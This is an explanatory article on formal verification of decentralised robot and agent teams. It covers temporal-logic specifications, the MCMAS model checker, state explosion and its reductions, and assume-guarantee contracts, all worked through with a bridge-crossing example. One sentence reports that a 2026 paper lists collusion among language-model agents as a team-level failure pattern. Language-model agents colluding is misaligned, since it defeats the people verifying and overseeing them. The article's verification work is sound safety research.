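# Formal verification of decentralised autonomous systems against a global specification

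## What does it mean for local controllers to satisfy a global specification?

A decentralised autonomous system is a team of robots, vehicles or software agents in which each member acts on its own observations and no central controller directs them. Formally verifying such a system means proving, usually with a computer program, that the team's joint behaviour meets a written specification. Much of the difficulty arises because engineers can program only the individual members, while the specification concerns all of them at once (for example, "no two drones ever collide" or "every parcel eventually leaves the warehouse").

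Engineers also test and simulate these systems. However, tests and simulations examine only part of a program's state space, the set of situations the program can get into, so they cannot support reliable conclusions about the whole (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019, *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*). When several processes run at once, their steps can interleave in so many orders that exhaustive testing is impossible (Lamport, 1977, *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*).

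*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024. Of these, 130 used model checking, which automatically searches a model's behaviours and either proves a formula or returns a run that violates it. Most of the papers (117) described the robots with a state-transition model, and most stated the properties in temporal logic (90 papers) or a probabilistic version of it (another 21). About a third of the papers, 58, combined model checking with a state-transition model and temporal logic.

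### Agents, global states and runs

Suppose two robots share a one-lane bridge. Each robot is either waiting at one end (W) or on the bridge (B), and both start out waiting. At each time step, both robots act simultaneously. A waiting robot either enters the bridge or keeps waiting, and a robot on the bridge leaves it and then waits to cross back.

Each robot is an agent, a component with its own local state (here W or B) that chooses its actions based on what it observes. Its local controller is the rule that maps its local state, or the history of its observations, to an action. The environment is everything else whose state matters, such as a traffic light at the bridgehead. The global state combines all the agents' local states with the environment's state, so (W,B) is the global state in which robot 1 waits and robot 2 is on the bridge.

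Research models have the same parts in richer form. In *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026), each agent has private variables, a set of environment variables it can observe, and a protocol that fixes its legal actions. In a well-formed model, every agent must always know which actions are legal for it. *Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) models physical vehicles. Each car on its two-lane highway has a position, a speed and an orientation, which change continuously, and a mode (cruise, switch left or switch right), which changes in jumps. A car acts on what a sensor returns, without reading another car's state. If the sensor is noisy, the model allows a mode change whenever at least one reading that the noise could have produced would permit it. A car's local state is the global state restricted to that car's own variables.

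A run is an infinite sequence of global states s₀ s₁ s₂ …, in which each state follows from the previous one in a single step. (If a system halts, by convention its last state repeats forever.) The controllers usually allow many runs, because the environment may behave in more than one way and the sensors may return more than one reading. Verifying local controllers C₁, …, Cₙ in an environment E against a formula φ therefore means checking whether every run they can produce together in E satisfies φ. A single run that violates φ, called a counterexample, shows that the controllers do not satisfy the specification.

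### Stating the specification

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) cites the ISO vocabulary's definition of a specification as a detailed formulation that definitively describes a system in order to develop or validate it. Ordinary rules of conduct are not detailed enough to meet this definition. The paper's example is Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, under which an overtaking driver should move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. A human driver can follow this rule, but verification requires defining which positions and speeds count as cutting in.

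A global specification is a formal statement of what the whole team must or must not do. The most common language for it is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for the verification of programs in 1977. Its smallest units are atomic propositions, plain statements that are true or false in a given global state. For the bridge, B1 is the proposition "robot 1 is on the bridge", B2 the same for robot 2, and W1 and W2 are the propositions that they are waiting. The usual logical signs (¬ for not, ∧ for and, → for if–then) join propositions together, and temporal operators place them in time. At position i of a run:

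- G φ ("always φ") holds if φ holds at every position from i onwards.
- F φ ("eventually φ") holds if φ holds at i or at some later position.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds if ψ holds at some position j ≥ i and φ holds at every position from i up to, but not including, j.
- X φ ("next φ") holds if φ holds at position i + 1.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. Until is the more basic operator, since F φ is shorthand for "true U φ", and G φ for ¬F ¬φ. Operators can also be nested. GF φ means that at every point φ holds then or later, so φ holds infinitely often. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) uses this pattern for a robot that has to keep returning to a room it patrols. G(φ → F ψ) means that every request φ eventually gets a response ψ. The order of the symbols matters. G ¬wet requires a robot to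 keep off a wet floor at all times, whereas ¬G wet rules out only a robot that stands on the wet floor forever.

Two robots on a one-lane bridge should never meet, and each should get across again and again. In LTL the specification has three parts:

G ¬(B1 ∧ B2)  and  GF B1  and  GF B2.

### Safety and liveness

The requirement that the robots never meet is a safety property, and the requirement that they keep crossing is a liveness property. Lamport introduced both terms. A safety property states that something will not happen, while a liveness property states that something must happen. In a later retrospective, Lamport wrote that safety concerns what the program is allowed to do and liveness concerns what it must eventually do.

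*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives exact definitions, treating a property as a set P of infinite runs. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning whose every continuation is also outside P. For example, once both robots are on the bridge, G ¬(B1 ∧ B2) is violated whatever they do next. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that lies in P. Even after robot 2 has waited for a million steps, GF B2 can still be satisfied, because robot 2 might start crossing now and never stop. The continuation can be any sequence of states, including sequences that the actual controllers would never produce. A finite run can therefore refute a safety property, but refuting a liveness property requires an infinite run, which in practice is a loop that the system can repeat forever without the required event happening.

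Many useful requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, W2 U B1, "robot 2 waits until robot 1 is on the bridge", fails if robot 2 enters first or if both robots wait forever. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. This split is useful because the two parts need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, while a liveness proof uses a quantity that cannot keep decreasing forever.

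### Three rules for the bridge

Suppose both robots follow an obvious rule, "enter if the bridge looks empty" (rule 1). In (W,W), both find the bridge empty and enter, so the global state becomes (B,B) and the specification fails after one step.

The obvious fix is to give one robot priority. Under rule 2, "robot 1 goes first", robot 1 enters whenever the bridge is empty, and robot 2 enters only if the bridge is empty and robot 1 is not waiting. The robots now never meet, but in this model robot 1 is always either waiting or on the bridge, so robot 2 never crosses.

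Rule 3 adds a marker at the bridge. The marker shows 1 or 2 and starts at 1. A waiting robot enters if the marker shows its number, and a robot that leaves the bridge flips the marker. The marker is part of the environment, so the global state now has a third entry.

| Rule | The run it produces | G ¬(B1 ∧ B2) | GF B1 | GF B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: enter if the bridge looks empty | (W,W), (B,B), and repeat | fails | holds | holds |
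| 2: robot 1 goes first | (W,W), (B,W), and repeat | holds | holds | fails |
| 3: turn marker | (W,W,1), (B,W,1), (W,W,2), (W,B,2), and repeat | holds | holds | holds |

For rule 3, the safety proof uses the invariant that a robot is on the bridge only if the marker shows its number. The invariant holds at the start because the bridge is empty. Every step preserves it, because a robot can enter only when the marker shows its number, and the marker changes only in the step in which that robot leaves. Since the marker never shows two numbers at once, the robots never meet. The liveness proof for robot 2 uses the number of steps until it is next on the bridge, which is 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the four global states of the run. This number falls by one at each step until it reaches 0, then restarts from 3, which gives GF B2. The argument for robot 1 is the same with the numbers exchanged. A model checker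 reaches these verdicts by searching the reachable global states. There are four here, but in general their number grows exponentially as agents are added.

Rule 1 fails even though each robot correctly finds the bridge empty when it checks. Lamport identified this problem in his proofs about concurrent programs. Showing that each process is consistent on its own does not show that the whole program is, because a step of one process can falsify a condition that another relies on. His method therefore has a second stage, which checks that no step of another process can falsify any such condition. Under rule 1, the condition "the bridge is empty" fails this check.

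Whether a rule satisfies the global specification also depends on how the agents' steps combine, so that has to be settled before the rule can be verified. Rule 1 would have been safe if the robots had moved one at a time, each looking and acting in a single step, because the second robot to move would have found the bridge occupied. That robot could still starve if its turns always came while the other was crossing. *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Systems with Petri nets* (2025) contains a similar example, with two trains that must never be in a tunnel together and a third agent as controller. The agents can synchronise on shared transitions or read one another's local states, and these two ways of composing them give different global behaviour.

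Sensible local rules, then, need not produce the intended joint behaviour, and the problem extends beyond toy bridges to robot swarms. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that engineers can specify each robot in the conventional way, yet how well the swarm performs depends on behaviour that emerges from the robots' interaction. In 2022 they found that the ISO standards for service and industrial robots addressed the safety of individual machines but did not ensure the safety of a swarm. For teams of agents built on language models, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists cascading failures and collusion among the patterns that no property of a single agent captures, and concludes that verification has to cover the joint execution of all the agents.

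### Checking, existence and construction

Everything so far has been about checking given controllers against a given specification, which produces either a proof or a counterexample. Whether any suitable controllers exist is a different question, though the two are easy to confuse. Rule 1's failure does not show that none exist, since rule 3 succeeds.

Sometimes no local controllers can satisfy the global specification. Suppose the bridge has no marker, the robots have no numbers, and both must run the same deterministic rule on what they observe of each other. They start alike and observe alike, so they act alike at every step. The only reachable global states are (W,W) and (B,B), so either the robots meet or neither ever crosses. Memory does not help, because both would remember the same things. This argument rules out every possible rule of that kind, which checking rules one at a time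 could not do. Research on strategic ability, including *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems*, addresses this kind of existence question by studying what agents with certain observations and actions can enforce.

Construction, or synthesis, goes further and produces the controllers. Tumova and colleagues state the basic version for one robot: given a model of the robot and a formula, find a behaviour that guarantees the formula. For a finite deterministic model, their graph search also determines whether a strategy exists, because if it finds no suitable path, no strategy satisfies the formula. In other settings, a failed search is weaker evidence that the specification is unrealisable, because the modelling assumptions may be too conservative, or the method may be incomplete and have missed a solution.

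All three questions take the specification as fixed, which also limits what "alignment" can mean in this field. *Semantic Fusion* (2026), a paper on decentralised agents, has "verifiable alignment" in its subtitle and concerns whether what each agent does locally agrees with a shared global semantics. Alignment in this sense means conforming to a written specification, and whether that specification captures what people intended is a separate question.

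An odd solution to the bridge problem shows the difference. The robots have their numbers again, but no marker. Robot 1 enters whenever the bridge is empty, and robot 2 enters exactly when robot 1 is on it. The run repeats (W,W), (B,W), (W,B). Robot 1 drives off in the same step in which robot 2 drives on, so they are never on the bridge together, both cross infinitely often, and all three formulas hold. A synthesis program would be right to return this pair of controllers. An owner who wanted a clear gap between crossings would have to specify it, for instance by adding G(B1 → X ¬B2) and G(B2 → X ¬B1). Rule 3 satisfies both added formulas, but the odd solution violates the first.

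## How does a model checker test a team of known size?

For a team of fixed size, a model checker can automate the work done by hand in the bridge table. It works out every global state that the local controllers can produce together and looks for a violation. MCMAS, an open-source multi-agent model checker distributed by Imperial College London, takes a separate description of each agent and builds the joint behaviour itself.

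### From local rules to global steps

Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, describe a team as an interpreted system, a kind of model that comes from the logic of knowledge. The environment counts as agent 0, and each agent i has four components:

- a finite set Lᵢ of local states;
- a finite set Actᵢ of actions;
- a protocol Pᵢ, which gives, for each local state, the non-empty set of actions the agent may take there;
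- a transition function τᵢ, which takes the agent's local state and the joint action (a₀, a₁, …, aₙ) and returns the agent's next local state.

The last two parts of the model are a set of initial global states and a list of the atomic propositions true in each global state. The protocol is the local controller. If it allows several actions in one local state, the checker has to consider all of them.

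Agents affect each other only through the joint action, which contains one action from every agent. A global step consists of one local step per agent, all under the same joint action. The notation lᵢ(s) means agent i's local state in the global state s. The global transition relation T contains the step from s to s′ under the joint action a exactly when, for every agent i, the protocol Pᵢ allows aᵢ in lᵢ(s), and τᵢ(lᵢ(s), a) = lᵢ(s′).

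In the bridge example with the turn marker, the robots' actions are enter, stay and leave, and the marker belongs to the environment. In state (W,W,1), the protocols allow only "enter" for robot 1 and "stay" for robot 2, so the next global state is (B,W,1). Robot 2 must read the marker to select "stay". MCMAS allows this if the modeller declares the marker observable, and then treats the marker as part of the robot's local state.

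The input language, ISPL (Interpreted Systems Programming Language), follows the definition closely. Robot 1 looks like this:

```
Agent Robot1
  Vars:
    place : {waiting, bridge};
  end Vars
  Actions = {enter, stay, leave};
  Protocol:
    place=waiting and Environment.turn=1 : {enter};
    place=waiting and Environment.turn=2 : {stay};
    place=bridge : {leave};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    place=bridge if Action=enter;
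    place=waiting if Action=leave;
  end Evolution
end Agent
```

The Evolution block is the transition function. If none of its conditions holds, the local state stays as it is. The environment's own block flips the marker when a robot leaves, with conditions such as `Robot1.Action=leave`. A later part of the file defines the propositions b1 and b2 (robot 1 or robot 2 is on the bridge) and lists the formulas to check:

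```
Formulae
  AG(!(b1 and b2));
  AG(AF(b1));
  AG(AF(b2));
end Formulae
```

These formulas are in CTL (computation tree logic), which puts A ("on every run from here") or E ("on some run from here") in front of each temporal operator. AG AF b2 means the same as the LTL formula GF B2. Some LTL formulas have no CTL equivalent, such as FG p ("from some point on, p holds forever").

Imperial College London's user manual, *MCMAS v1.2.2*, states that every agent in the modelling language can see every other agent's actions, so a transition function may use information that a real robot could not get. The manual also gives a small model in which a single setting determines whether one formula is true. The model has four counters, three of them belonging to one agent. By default, that agent updates only one of its counters at each step, which gives three possible next states. Under the alternative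 setting, it updates all three at once, which gives one.

### The search

MCMAS first computes the reachable states. Let S₀ be the set of initial states, and let image(X) be the set of states that some state in X can reach in one step. The program repeats

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ image(Sₖ)

until the set stops growing, which must happen because the model is finite. For the bridge, S₀ contains only (W,W,1). The next three rounds add (B,W,1), (W,W,2) and (W,B,2). A fourth round leads back to (W,W,1) and adds nothing. There are eight possible states (two places for each robot and two marker values), and four of them are reachable.

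To check a safety property, the program can work backwards from the bad states. Let Z₀ be the set of states that violate the property, and let pre(X) be the set of states with at least one successor in X. The program repeats

Zₖ₊₁ = Zₖ ∪ pre(Zₖ)

until nothing changes. The final set, a fixed point of this operation, contains every state from which the team can reach a violation. The property holds if no initial state is in it.

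The bridge has eight possible states, and the bad ones are (B,B,1) and (B,B,2). A robot on the bridge always leaves it at the next step, so a bad state could arise only if both robots entered together, which the marker prevents. Since no state leads to a bad state, the search stops after one round. The team is safe because (W,W,1) is outside the final set.

With Rule 1 ("enter if the bridge looks empty"), the checker instead finds a violation. If we leave out the environment variable that records whether the bridge is empty, the only bad state is (B,B). Its predecessor is (W,W), which is also the initial state. To build the counterexample, the checker starts at the initial state and repeatedly moves to a successor that was added to the set in an earlier round, which gives the run (W,W), (B,B). This is a shortest violating run because each round goes back exactly one step.

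(For a plain safety property, the forward search would be enough, since the checker could stop at the first bad state it reached. The backward computation is needed for formulas that contain other formulas. MCMAS evaluates the innermost part first, finds the set of states where it holds, and treats that set like an atomic proposition in the next part.)

Liveness needs a different backward step. To find the states that satisfy AF b2, the program starts with those where robot 2 is on the bridge and adds a state only when all its successors are already in the set. Under the turn-marker rule, it starts with (W,B,2) and adds (W,W,2), (B,W,1) and (W,W,1), one in each round. The round in which a state is added equals the number of steps until robot 2 is on the bridge, so the search computes the decreasing quantity that the hand proof of liveness needed. Under rule 2, where robot 1 always goes first,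 no reachable state has robot 2 on the bridge, so the set stays empty. The counterexample is the loop (W,W), (B,W), which the robots repeat forever.

Sometimes such a loop is an artefact of the model. In an example from the manual, a sender repeats a message over an unreliable channel until the receiver acknowledges it. The model allows the channel to drop every message, so "the message eventually gets through" is false. MCMAS lets the modeller add a fairness condition, a formula that must hold infinitely often, and then ignores runs that break it. If the channel has to work in both directions infinitely often, the requirement becomes true. The proof then depends on the real channel behaving that way.

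### State explosion

The example extends to n robots if the marker shows a number from 1 to n and each robot that leaves the bridge advances it to the next number. There are then n × 2ⁿ possible global states, but only 2n are reachable, because for each marker value the bridge is either empty or occupied by the robot with that number. With 20 robots, a program that works forwards from the initial state visits only 40 of the 20,971,520 possible states.

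The turn marker keeps the number of states down because it lets only one robot act at a time. If 20 robots could each move between two rooms at any time, every combination would be reachable, giving 1,048,576 states, and each further robot would double the number. This is state explosion, the exponential growth of the state space with the number of agents or variables. Lomuscio and colleagues call it the fundamental challenge in model checking. Searching each state takes little computation, so most work on larger teams tries to avoid handling the states one by one.

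### Binary decision diagrams

An explicit-state checker stores each global state separately. MCMAS is symbolic. It encodes each state as a string of bits and represents a set of states as a Boolean function that is true for exactly the strings in the set. It stores that function as an ordered binary decision diagram (BDD).

A binary decision diagram can be built from a tree that tests the bits in a fixed order and ends each path in a leaf marked 0 or 1. Merging all identical subtrees and deleting every test whose two branches lead to the same place turns the tree into the diagram. Lomuscio and colleagues illustrate this with ¬x₁ ∨ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ ¬x₃), whose tree of 15 nodes shrinks to 5.

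A diagram can be much smaller than a list of the states it represents. In the 20-robot bridge model, there are 20,971,100 bad states, those with at least two robots on the bridge, but their diagram has only 40 nodes, including the two leaves. A bad state can be recognised by going through the robots in order and remembering only whether the number on the bridge so far is zero or one, because a second robot settles the answer. The diagram therefore needs at most two nodes for each robot and none for the marker.

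Union, intersection, image and pre all work directly on diagrams, so one operation can process millions of states. During the forward search, MCMAS keeps a separate transition relation for each agent and intersects these relations with the current set of states to find the next set. This avoids building the whole transition relation T as a single diagram.

How well this works depends on how many earlier test results the diagram must record at once, which depends on the order of the tests. Suppose a car park has 20 bays on the left and 20 on the right, and the diagram represents the states in which each left bay is occupied exactly when the bay opposite is. If the diagram tests opposite bays one after the other, it only has to record one result at a time, and 62 nodes are enough. If it tests all the left bays first, it must record all 20 results, which takes more than a million nodes. For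 some functions, such as the middle digits of the product of two binary numbers, every order gives an exponentially large diagram.

Finding a good order is hard, so checkers try to improve it during the run. Lomuscio and colleagues measured the effect of this reordering on NuSMV, a widely used symbolic model checker. On one protocol with 20 participants, reordering cut the time from 3,151 seconds to 0.27 seconds and the memory from 4.9 gigabytes to 14 megabytes. But on a card game with 10 cards, it about doubled the time, from 508 to 1,036 seconds.

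### What MCMAS could check in 2015

That protocol is the dining cryptographers, a standard benchmark for these tools. A group of cryptographers at a round table want to find out whether one of them has paid for dinner, without learning who. Each tosses a coin that only one neighbour can also see, then announces whether the two coins in view are the same or different. A cryptographer who has paid announces the opposite. If an odd number of them announce "different", one of them paid.

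Lomuscio and colleagues checked that the protocol hides the payer's identity, which is a property about what each agent knows. They compared MCMAS with MCK and MCTK, two other checkers that handle such properties, on a desktop computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, and stopped any run after 24 hours.

| Cryptographers | MCMAS | MCTK | MCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 s | 0.13 s | 75 s |
| 20 | 0.67 s | 35 s | 47,937 s |
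| 30 | 1.5 s | 2.9 s | over 24 h |
| 50 | 13 s | 72 s | over 24 h |
| 60 | 14 s | over 24 h | over 24 h |

With three cryptographers there are 32 initial states, because the coin tosses have eight outcomes and there are four possible payers (the three cryptographers and one outsider). With 60 cryptographers there are about 7 × 10¹⁹, far too many to list. The method's running time does not rise steadily with the number of cryptographers. In the table, MCTK took 35 seconds for 20 cryptographers but only 3 seconds for 30.

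On a plain temporal property of the same protocol, NuSMV was faster than MCMAS with 150 cryptographers (397 seconds against 1,916) but slower with 200 (2,560 against 841). With 250, MCMAS finished in 51 minutes and NuSMV timed out. The card game was much harder for both. MCMAS took almost five hours with 14 cards and did not finish with 16, while NuSMV failed at 12. The 14-card model has only 129 BDD variables, against 2,253 for the 250 cryptographers. The card game is probably harder despite this because its state depends on every card already played, whereas the cryptographers' protocol depends only on whether the number of announcements is odd or even, which takes one bit to store.

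Team size is an equally poor guide to how long a check takes. In a puzzle about children working out whether their own foreheads are muddy, MCMAS handled 120 children in 17 minutes with its default variable order. In the hundred prisoners puzzle, the check for the largest team in the published results, 25 prisoners, took almost two and a half hours.

For most of these models, the paper gives the number of BDD variables rather than the number of states. The exceptions come from web services and business processes. One was a contract for buying and installing software, with a client, several suppliers and penalties for breach. It had about a million reachable states and took a few seconds to check. The same line of work handled models of up to 10¹² states "with no difficulty". The tests were run by MCMAS's developers and covered only a handful of models, so the results do not show how the tools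 rank in general. The paper claims only that MCMAS performs broadly in line with NuSMV.

### Making the model smaller

Symmetry reduction is another way to handle a large team. Before the search starts, it merges states that differ only in ways that don't affect the property. If 20 identical robots move between two rooms and the property depends only on how many are in each, 21 states can replace the original 1,048,576. The property has to be symmetric too, because the reduced model doesn't record which robot is which. It can be used to check that no two robots meet, but not that robot 2 keeps crossing.

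*Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to Alpha, an algorithm meant to keep a swarm of robots within wireless range of one another. The robots move on a square grid. If the whole swarm shifts two cells north, the robots' positions relative to each other stay the same, but an ordinary model counts the result as a new state. The paper's relative encoding fixes the position and direction of one reference robot and records the other robots relative to it. When the reference robot moves north, the model moves all the others south.

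On an 8 × 8 grid, each robot has 64 positions, four directions and a motion variable with two values, which makes 512 local states. Three robots that take turns have 512³ × 3, or about 403 million, possible global states. The relative model fixes the reference robot's position and direction, which divides this number by 256, but adds a two-valued variable, which doubles it, leaving about 3.1 million. The number of reachable states fell from 1.1 million to 0.2 million when the robots took strict turns, and from 68.1 million to 0.5 million when they could move in any order, as long as each always moved again eventually.

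Antuña and colleagues ran both encodings in NuSMV, on a computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, to check whether all the robots are eventually connected. For three robots, changing the encoding raised the largest grid they could verify from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16. On a 6 × 6 grid, it cut the time from almost 10 hours to 7 minutes.

Adding a robot still made checking much harder than enlarging the grid did. In the relative encoding, enlarging the grid from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16 multiplies the possible states of three robots by 16, while adding a fourth robot on the 8 × 8 grid multiplies them by 512. Even on the 6 × 6 grid, NuSMV could not complete the check for four robots within the five-day limit. It found a counterexample after the researchers restricted the starting positions, which was enough to refute the property.

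The experiments also show that results for small models may not hold for larger ones. With three robots, the property held on grids of up to 4 × 4 but failed on a 5 × 5 grid, where a robot could lose contact and never regain it. (Proofs that cover every team size need other methods.) The researchers also wrote a second, more detailed model of Alpha, which gave different results from the first. They thought the new results were closer to the algorithm's intended behaviour, but left open whether either model was wrong.

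Partial-order reduction deals with a different source of extra states, the order in which independent steps occur. Suppose that 20 agents each have one step to take, in any order, and that none of the steps affects another. Each subset of completed steps is a separate state, so there are again 1,048,576 states, though every order ends in the same one. If the property does not depend on the intermediate states, the checker can follow a single order and visit 21 states. The bridge model would gain nothing from this, because its robots act simultaneously.

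*STV+Reductions* (Kurpiewski, Pazderski and colleagues, 2021) builds this method into an explicit-state checker for what groups of agents can achieve. The user has to supply the propositions that matter to the formula, so that the reduction keeps the steps that affect them. The tool can also check in polynomial time whether a smaller, hand-made model is equivalent to the original for a given group of agents. Finding such a model automatically is at least as hard as the verification itself. Kurpiewski and colleagues wrote at the time that state explosion still limited verification to toy models of voting procedures. *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) presents a tool that instead removes variables chosen by the user, in a way that preserves the truth of formulas about all runs.

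### Sizes since 2025

MCMAS is still in use. Imperial College London lists version 1.3.0 as its latest public release, and *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) uses it to produce plans for software agents. Some newer tools are designed more for flexibility than size. *VITAMIN* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) presents a framework that lets users combine different kinds of model with different logics, and *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025) extended the framework to properties with real-time limits.

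The newest measurements here come from *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, October 2025), which tested a checker for formulas about what a group of agents can enforce whatever the others do. On a system of counters whose runs end after a fixed number of steps, the symbolic version checked over 3 million states in under an hour and a half. An explicit-state version of the same method took more than 27 hours to check nearly 500,000. In a more realistic model, where two agents defend five computer servers against one attacker, the symbolic version checked over a million states in less than an hour.

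These figures are not directly comparable with the 10¹² states of 2015, because checking what agents can enforce requires searching their possible strategies, which is much harder than checking whether fixed controllers keep two robots apart. Progress is clearer on a benchmark that both older and newer tools can run. On a scheduling problem with six processes and 257 states, the new checker took 21 seconds, while an older extension of MCMAS took 60,851 seconds (almost 17 hours).

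The formula can also become the bottleneck. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli kept a model at about 1,000 states and lengthened a formula requiring each event in a list to happen at some point (the second no earlier than one step into the run, the third no earlier than two, and so on). The model checker first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that tracks which events have yet to happen. The running time grew steadily up to 11 events and exponentially from 12. At 19 events, all three translation programs ran out of resources.

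## When do guarantees about each agent add up to a guarantee about the team?

Ten agents with 100 local states each can have up to 10²⁰ global states, but they have only 1,000 local states in total. Compositional verification tries to work with the local states instead of building the global state space. It checks each agent separately against a requirement on that agent alone, then proves that the results together imply the global specification.

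Few agents can meet their requirements regardless of what the others do. A robot in a corridor, for example, cannot avoid a collision if an oncoming robot swerves into it. Verifying each agent therefore means making assumptions about its neighbours and checking that those assumptions are true.

### Contracts

An assume-guarantee contract is one component's promise to behave in a certain way provided the others behave as assumed. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) uses the standard definitions. Let M be the set of all behaviours of the whole team. A contract is a pair (A, G) of subsets of M, where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. A component satisfies the contract if each of its behaviours that lies in A also lies in G, and the contract does not restrict its behaviours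 outside A.

It follows that the part of G outside A makes no difference, so two contracts can look different and still mean the same. Saturation removes this ambiguity by replacing G with G ∪ (M \ A), the set of behaviours that either meet the guarantee or break the assumption. A component then satisfies the contract exactly when all its behaviours lie in G. For saturated contracts:

- (A₂, G₂) refines (A₁, G₁) if A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁. The refined contract assumes no more and guarantees no less, so any component that satisfies it also satisfies the original.
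- The composition of (A₁, G₁), …, (Aₙ, Gₙ) has the guarantee G = G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ and the assumption A = (A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ) ∪ (M \ G).

The global specification is a contract, (M, Φ), where Φ is the set of behaviours that satisfy it. Its assumption is M because the team must satisfy the specification unconditionally. The local contracts are sufficient if their composition refines (M, Φ).

### Two robots in a corridor

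Suppose two robots drive towards each other along a corridor, and each has its own half of the width. Robot 1's contract assumes that robot 2 keeps to its half and guarantees that robot 1 keeps to its own. Robot 2's contract is the same with the robots swapped. The global specification is that both keep to their halves.

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 1's contract | Robot 2's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
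| keeps | keeps | met | met |
| keeps | strays | met | broken |
| strays | keeps | broken | met |
| strays | strays | met | met |

When both robots stray, each breaks the other's assumption, so neither is bound by its promise. Both contracts still hold, even though the robots may crash. This problem is called circularity.

The formal definitions give the same answer. The composed guarantee contains the runs in which both robots keep to their halves and those in which both stray. The composed assumption contains every run except those in which both stray. The composition therefore assumes that the robots never both stray, which is what it was supposed to guarantee, so it does not refine the global contract.

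One fix is to make robot 1's guarantee unconditional. If robot 1 keeps to its half whatever happens, robot 2's assumption is always true, so robot 2 has to keep to its half as well. This demands more of robot 1's controller, which now has to keep the robot in its half even when robot 2 swerves towards it.

### When the contracts suffice

Kanno and colleagues worked out exactly which sets of contracts have this problem. In their setting, each agent i has a formula φᵢ about its own behaviour, and the global specification is the conjunction of these formulas. Some but not all of agent i's behaviours satisfy φᵢ, and Sᵢ is the set of those that do. For each neighbour j whose actions physically affect it, agent i assumes that j's behaviour lies in a set W(i,j). Agent i's contract guarantees φᵢ as long as these assumptions hold.

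Their theorem states that the contracts imply the global specification if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- **Inclusion:** Sⱼ ⊆ W(i,j) for every agent i and every neighbour j. Any behaviour that satisfies j's specification also satisfies what i assumes about j.
- **No cycle:** Draw an arrow from j to i whenever j is capable of some behaviour outside W(i,j), so that j could break i's assumption. The resulting graph has no cycle.

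The corridor contracts pass the inclusion test, but each robot's promise depends on the other's, so the arrows between them form a cycle. Making robot 1's promise unconditional removes one arrow and breaks the cycle.

To see why the conditions suffice, take a run in which every agent meets its contract, and suppose that agent 3's assumption about agent 2 fails. Agent 2's behaviour then lies outside W(3,2), so by inclusion it also lies outside S₂, and agent 2 has violated its own specification. Since agent 2 still meets its contract, one of its own assumptions must have failed, and the same argument applies to the neighbour responsible. Because there are finitely many agents, repeating the argument eventually leads back to an agent already visited. Each step follows an arrow in the graph, so the graph has a cycle. If the graph has no cycle, no assumption can fail, and every agent satisfies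 its specification.

For the converse, suppose inclusion fails for agents 2 and 3. Agent 2 can then satisfy its own specification in a way that breaks agent 3's assumption, so agent 3 can violate its specification while every contract still holds. If there is a cycle instead, suppose every agent on it breaks the next one's assumption. Their contracts then no longer constrain any of them, as with the two straying robots, and at least one of them can violate its specification.

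The first half of this theorem was already known. Kanno and colleagues added the converse, which shows that some combination of behaviours meets every contract but violates the specification. The actual controllers may never produce that combination, so a team with circular contracts can still be safe. Proving it safe requires some fact about the controllers that the contracts leave out.

The theorem also applies only when the specification splits into formulas about single agents. The bridge requirement G ¬(B1 ∧ B2) does not, because it concerns both robots at once. An engineer would first have to find local formulas that imply it, as the two halves of the corridor rule out a head-on collision. (Splitting a global LTL formula in order to construct controllers is a separate problem.)

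### Promises that last one step longer

Controllers choose the next move from what has already happened. Suppose both robots start in their own halves, and each contract now requires its robot to stay in its half up to step t + 1 if the other robot has stayed in its half up to step t. If either robot ever strayed, there would be a first step at which this happened. Both robots would have stayed in their halves until then, so the straying robot would be breaking its contract. Therefore, if both robots meet their contracts, neither ever strays. The original contracts did not guarantee this because they allowed both robots to stray at the same moment.

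Kanno and colleagues trace this remedy to *Conjoining Specifications*, a 1995 paper by Abadi and Lamport. The remedy lets all neighbours make assumptions about each other, but every controller has to satisfy the stronger promise. Kanno and colleagues know of no method that constructs such controllers for temporal-logic specifications in general. Liveness properties show why this is hard. If two robots at a doorway each promise to go through eventually, provided the other does, both can wait forever without breaking their promises. The argument about the first bad step does not apply here, because no single step is bad.

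### Does checking agents separately save time?

Dewes and Dimitrova (2025) report the best measurements on this question in *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements*. Their specifications score each run between 0 and 1 instead of marking it pass or fail. Each agent's outputs depend only on earlier inputs, and the proof that the contracts work goes through the run step by step, much like the corridor argument.

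In the main example, two trucks carry goods to a building site and a third vehicle provides a video feed. Half of the score comes from a shared requirement that the video vehicle and at least one truck respond promptly to every call. Each vehicle's own requirements contribute a sixth. A truck gets half marks for its own requirements if it ever travels in bad weather, and none if it stops returning to base for two steps at a time.

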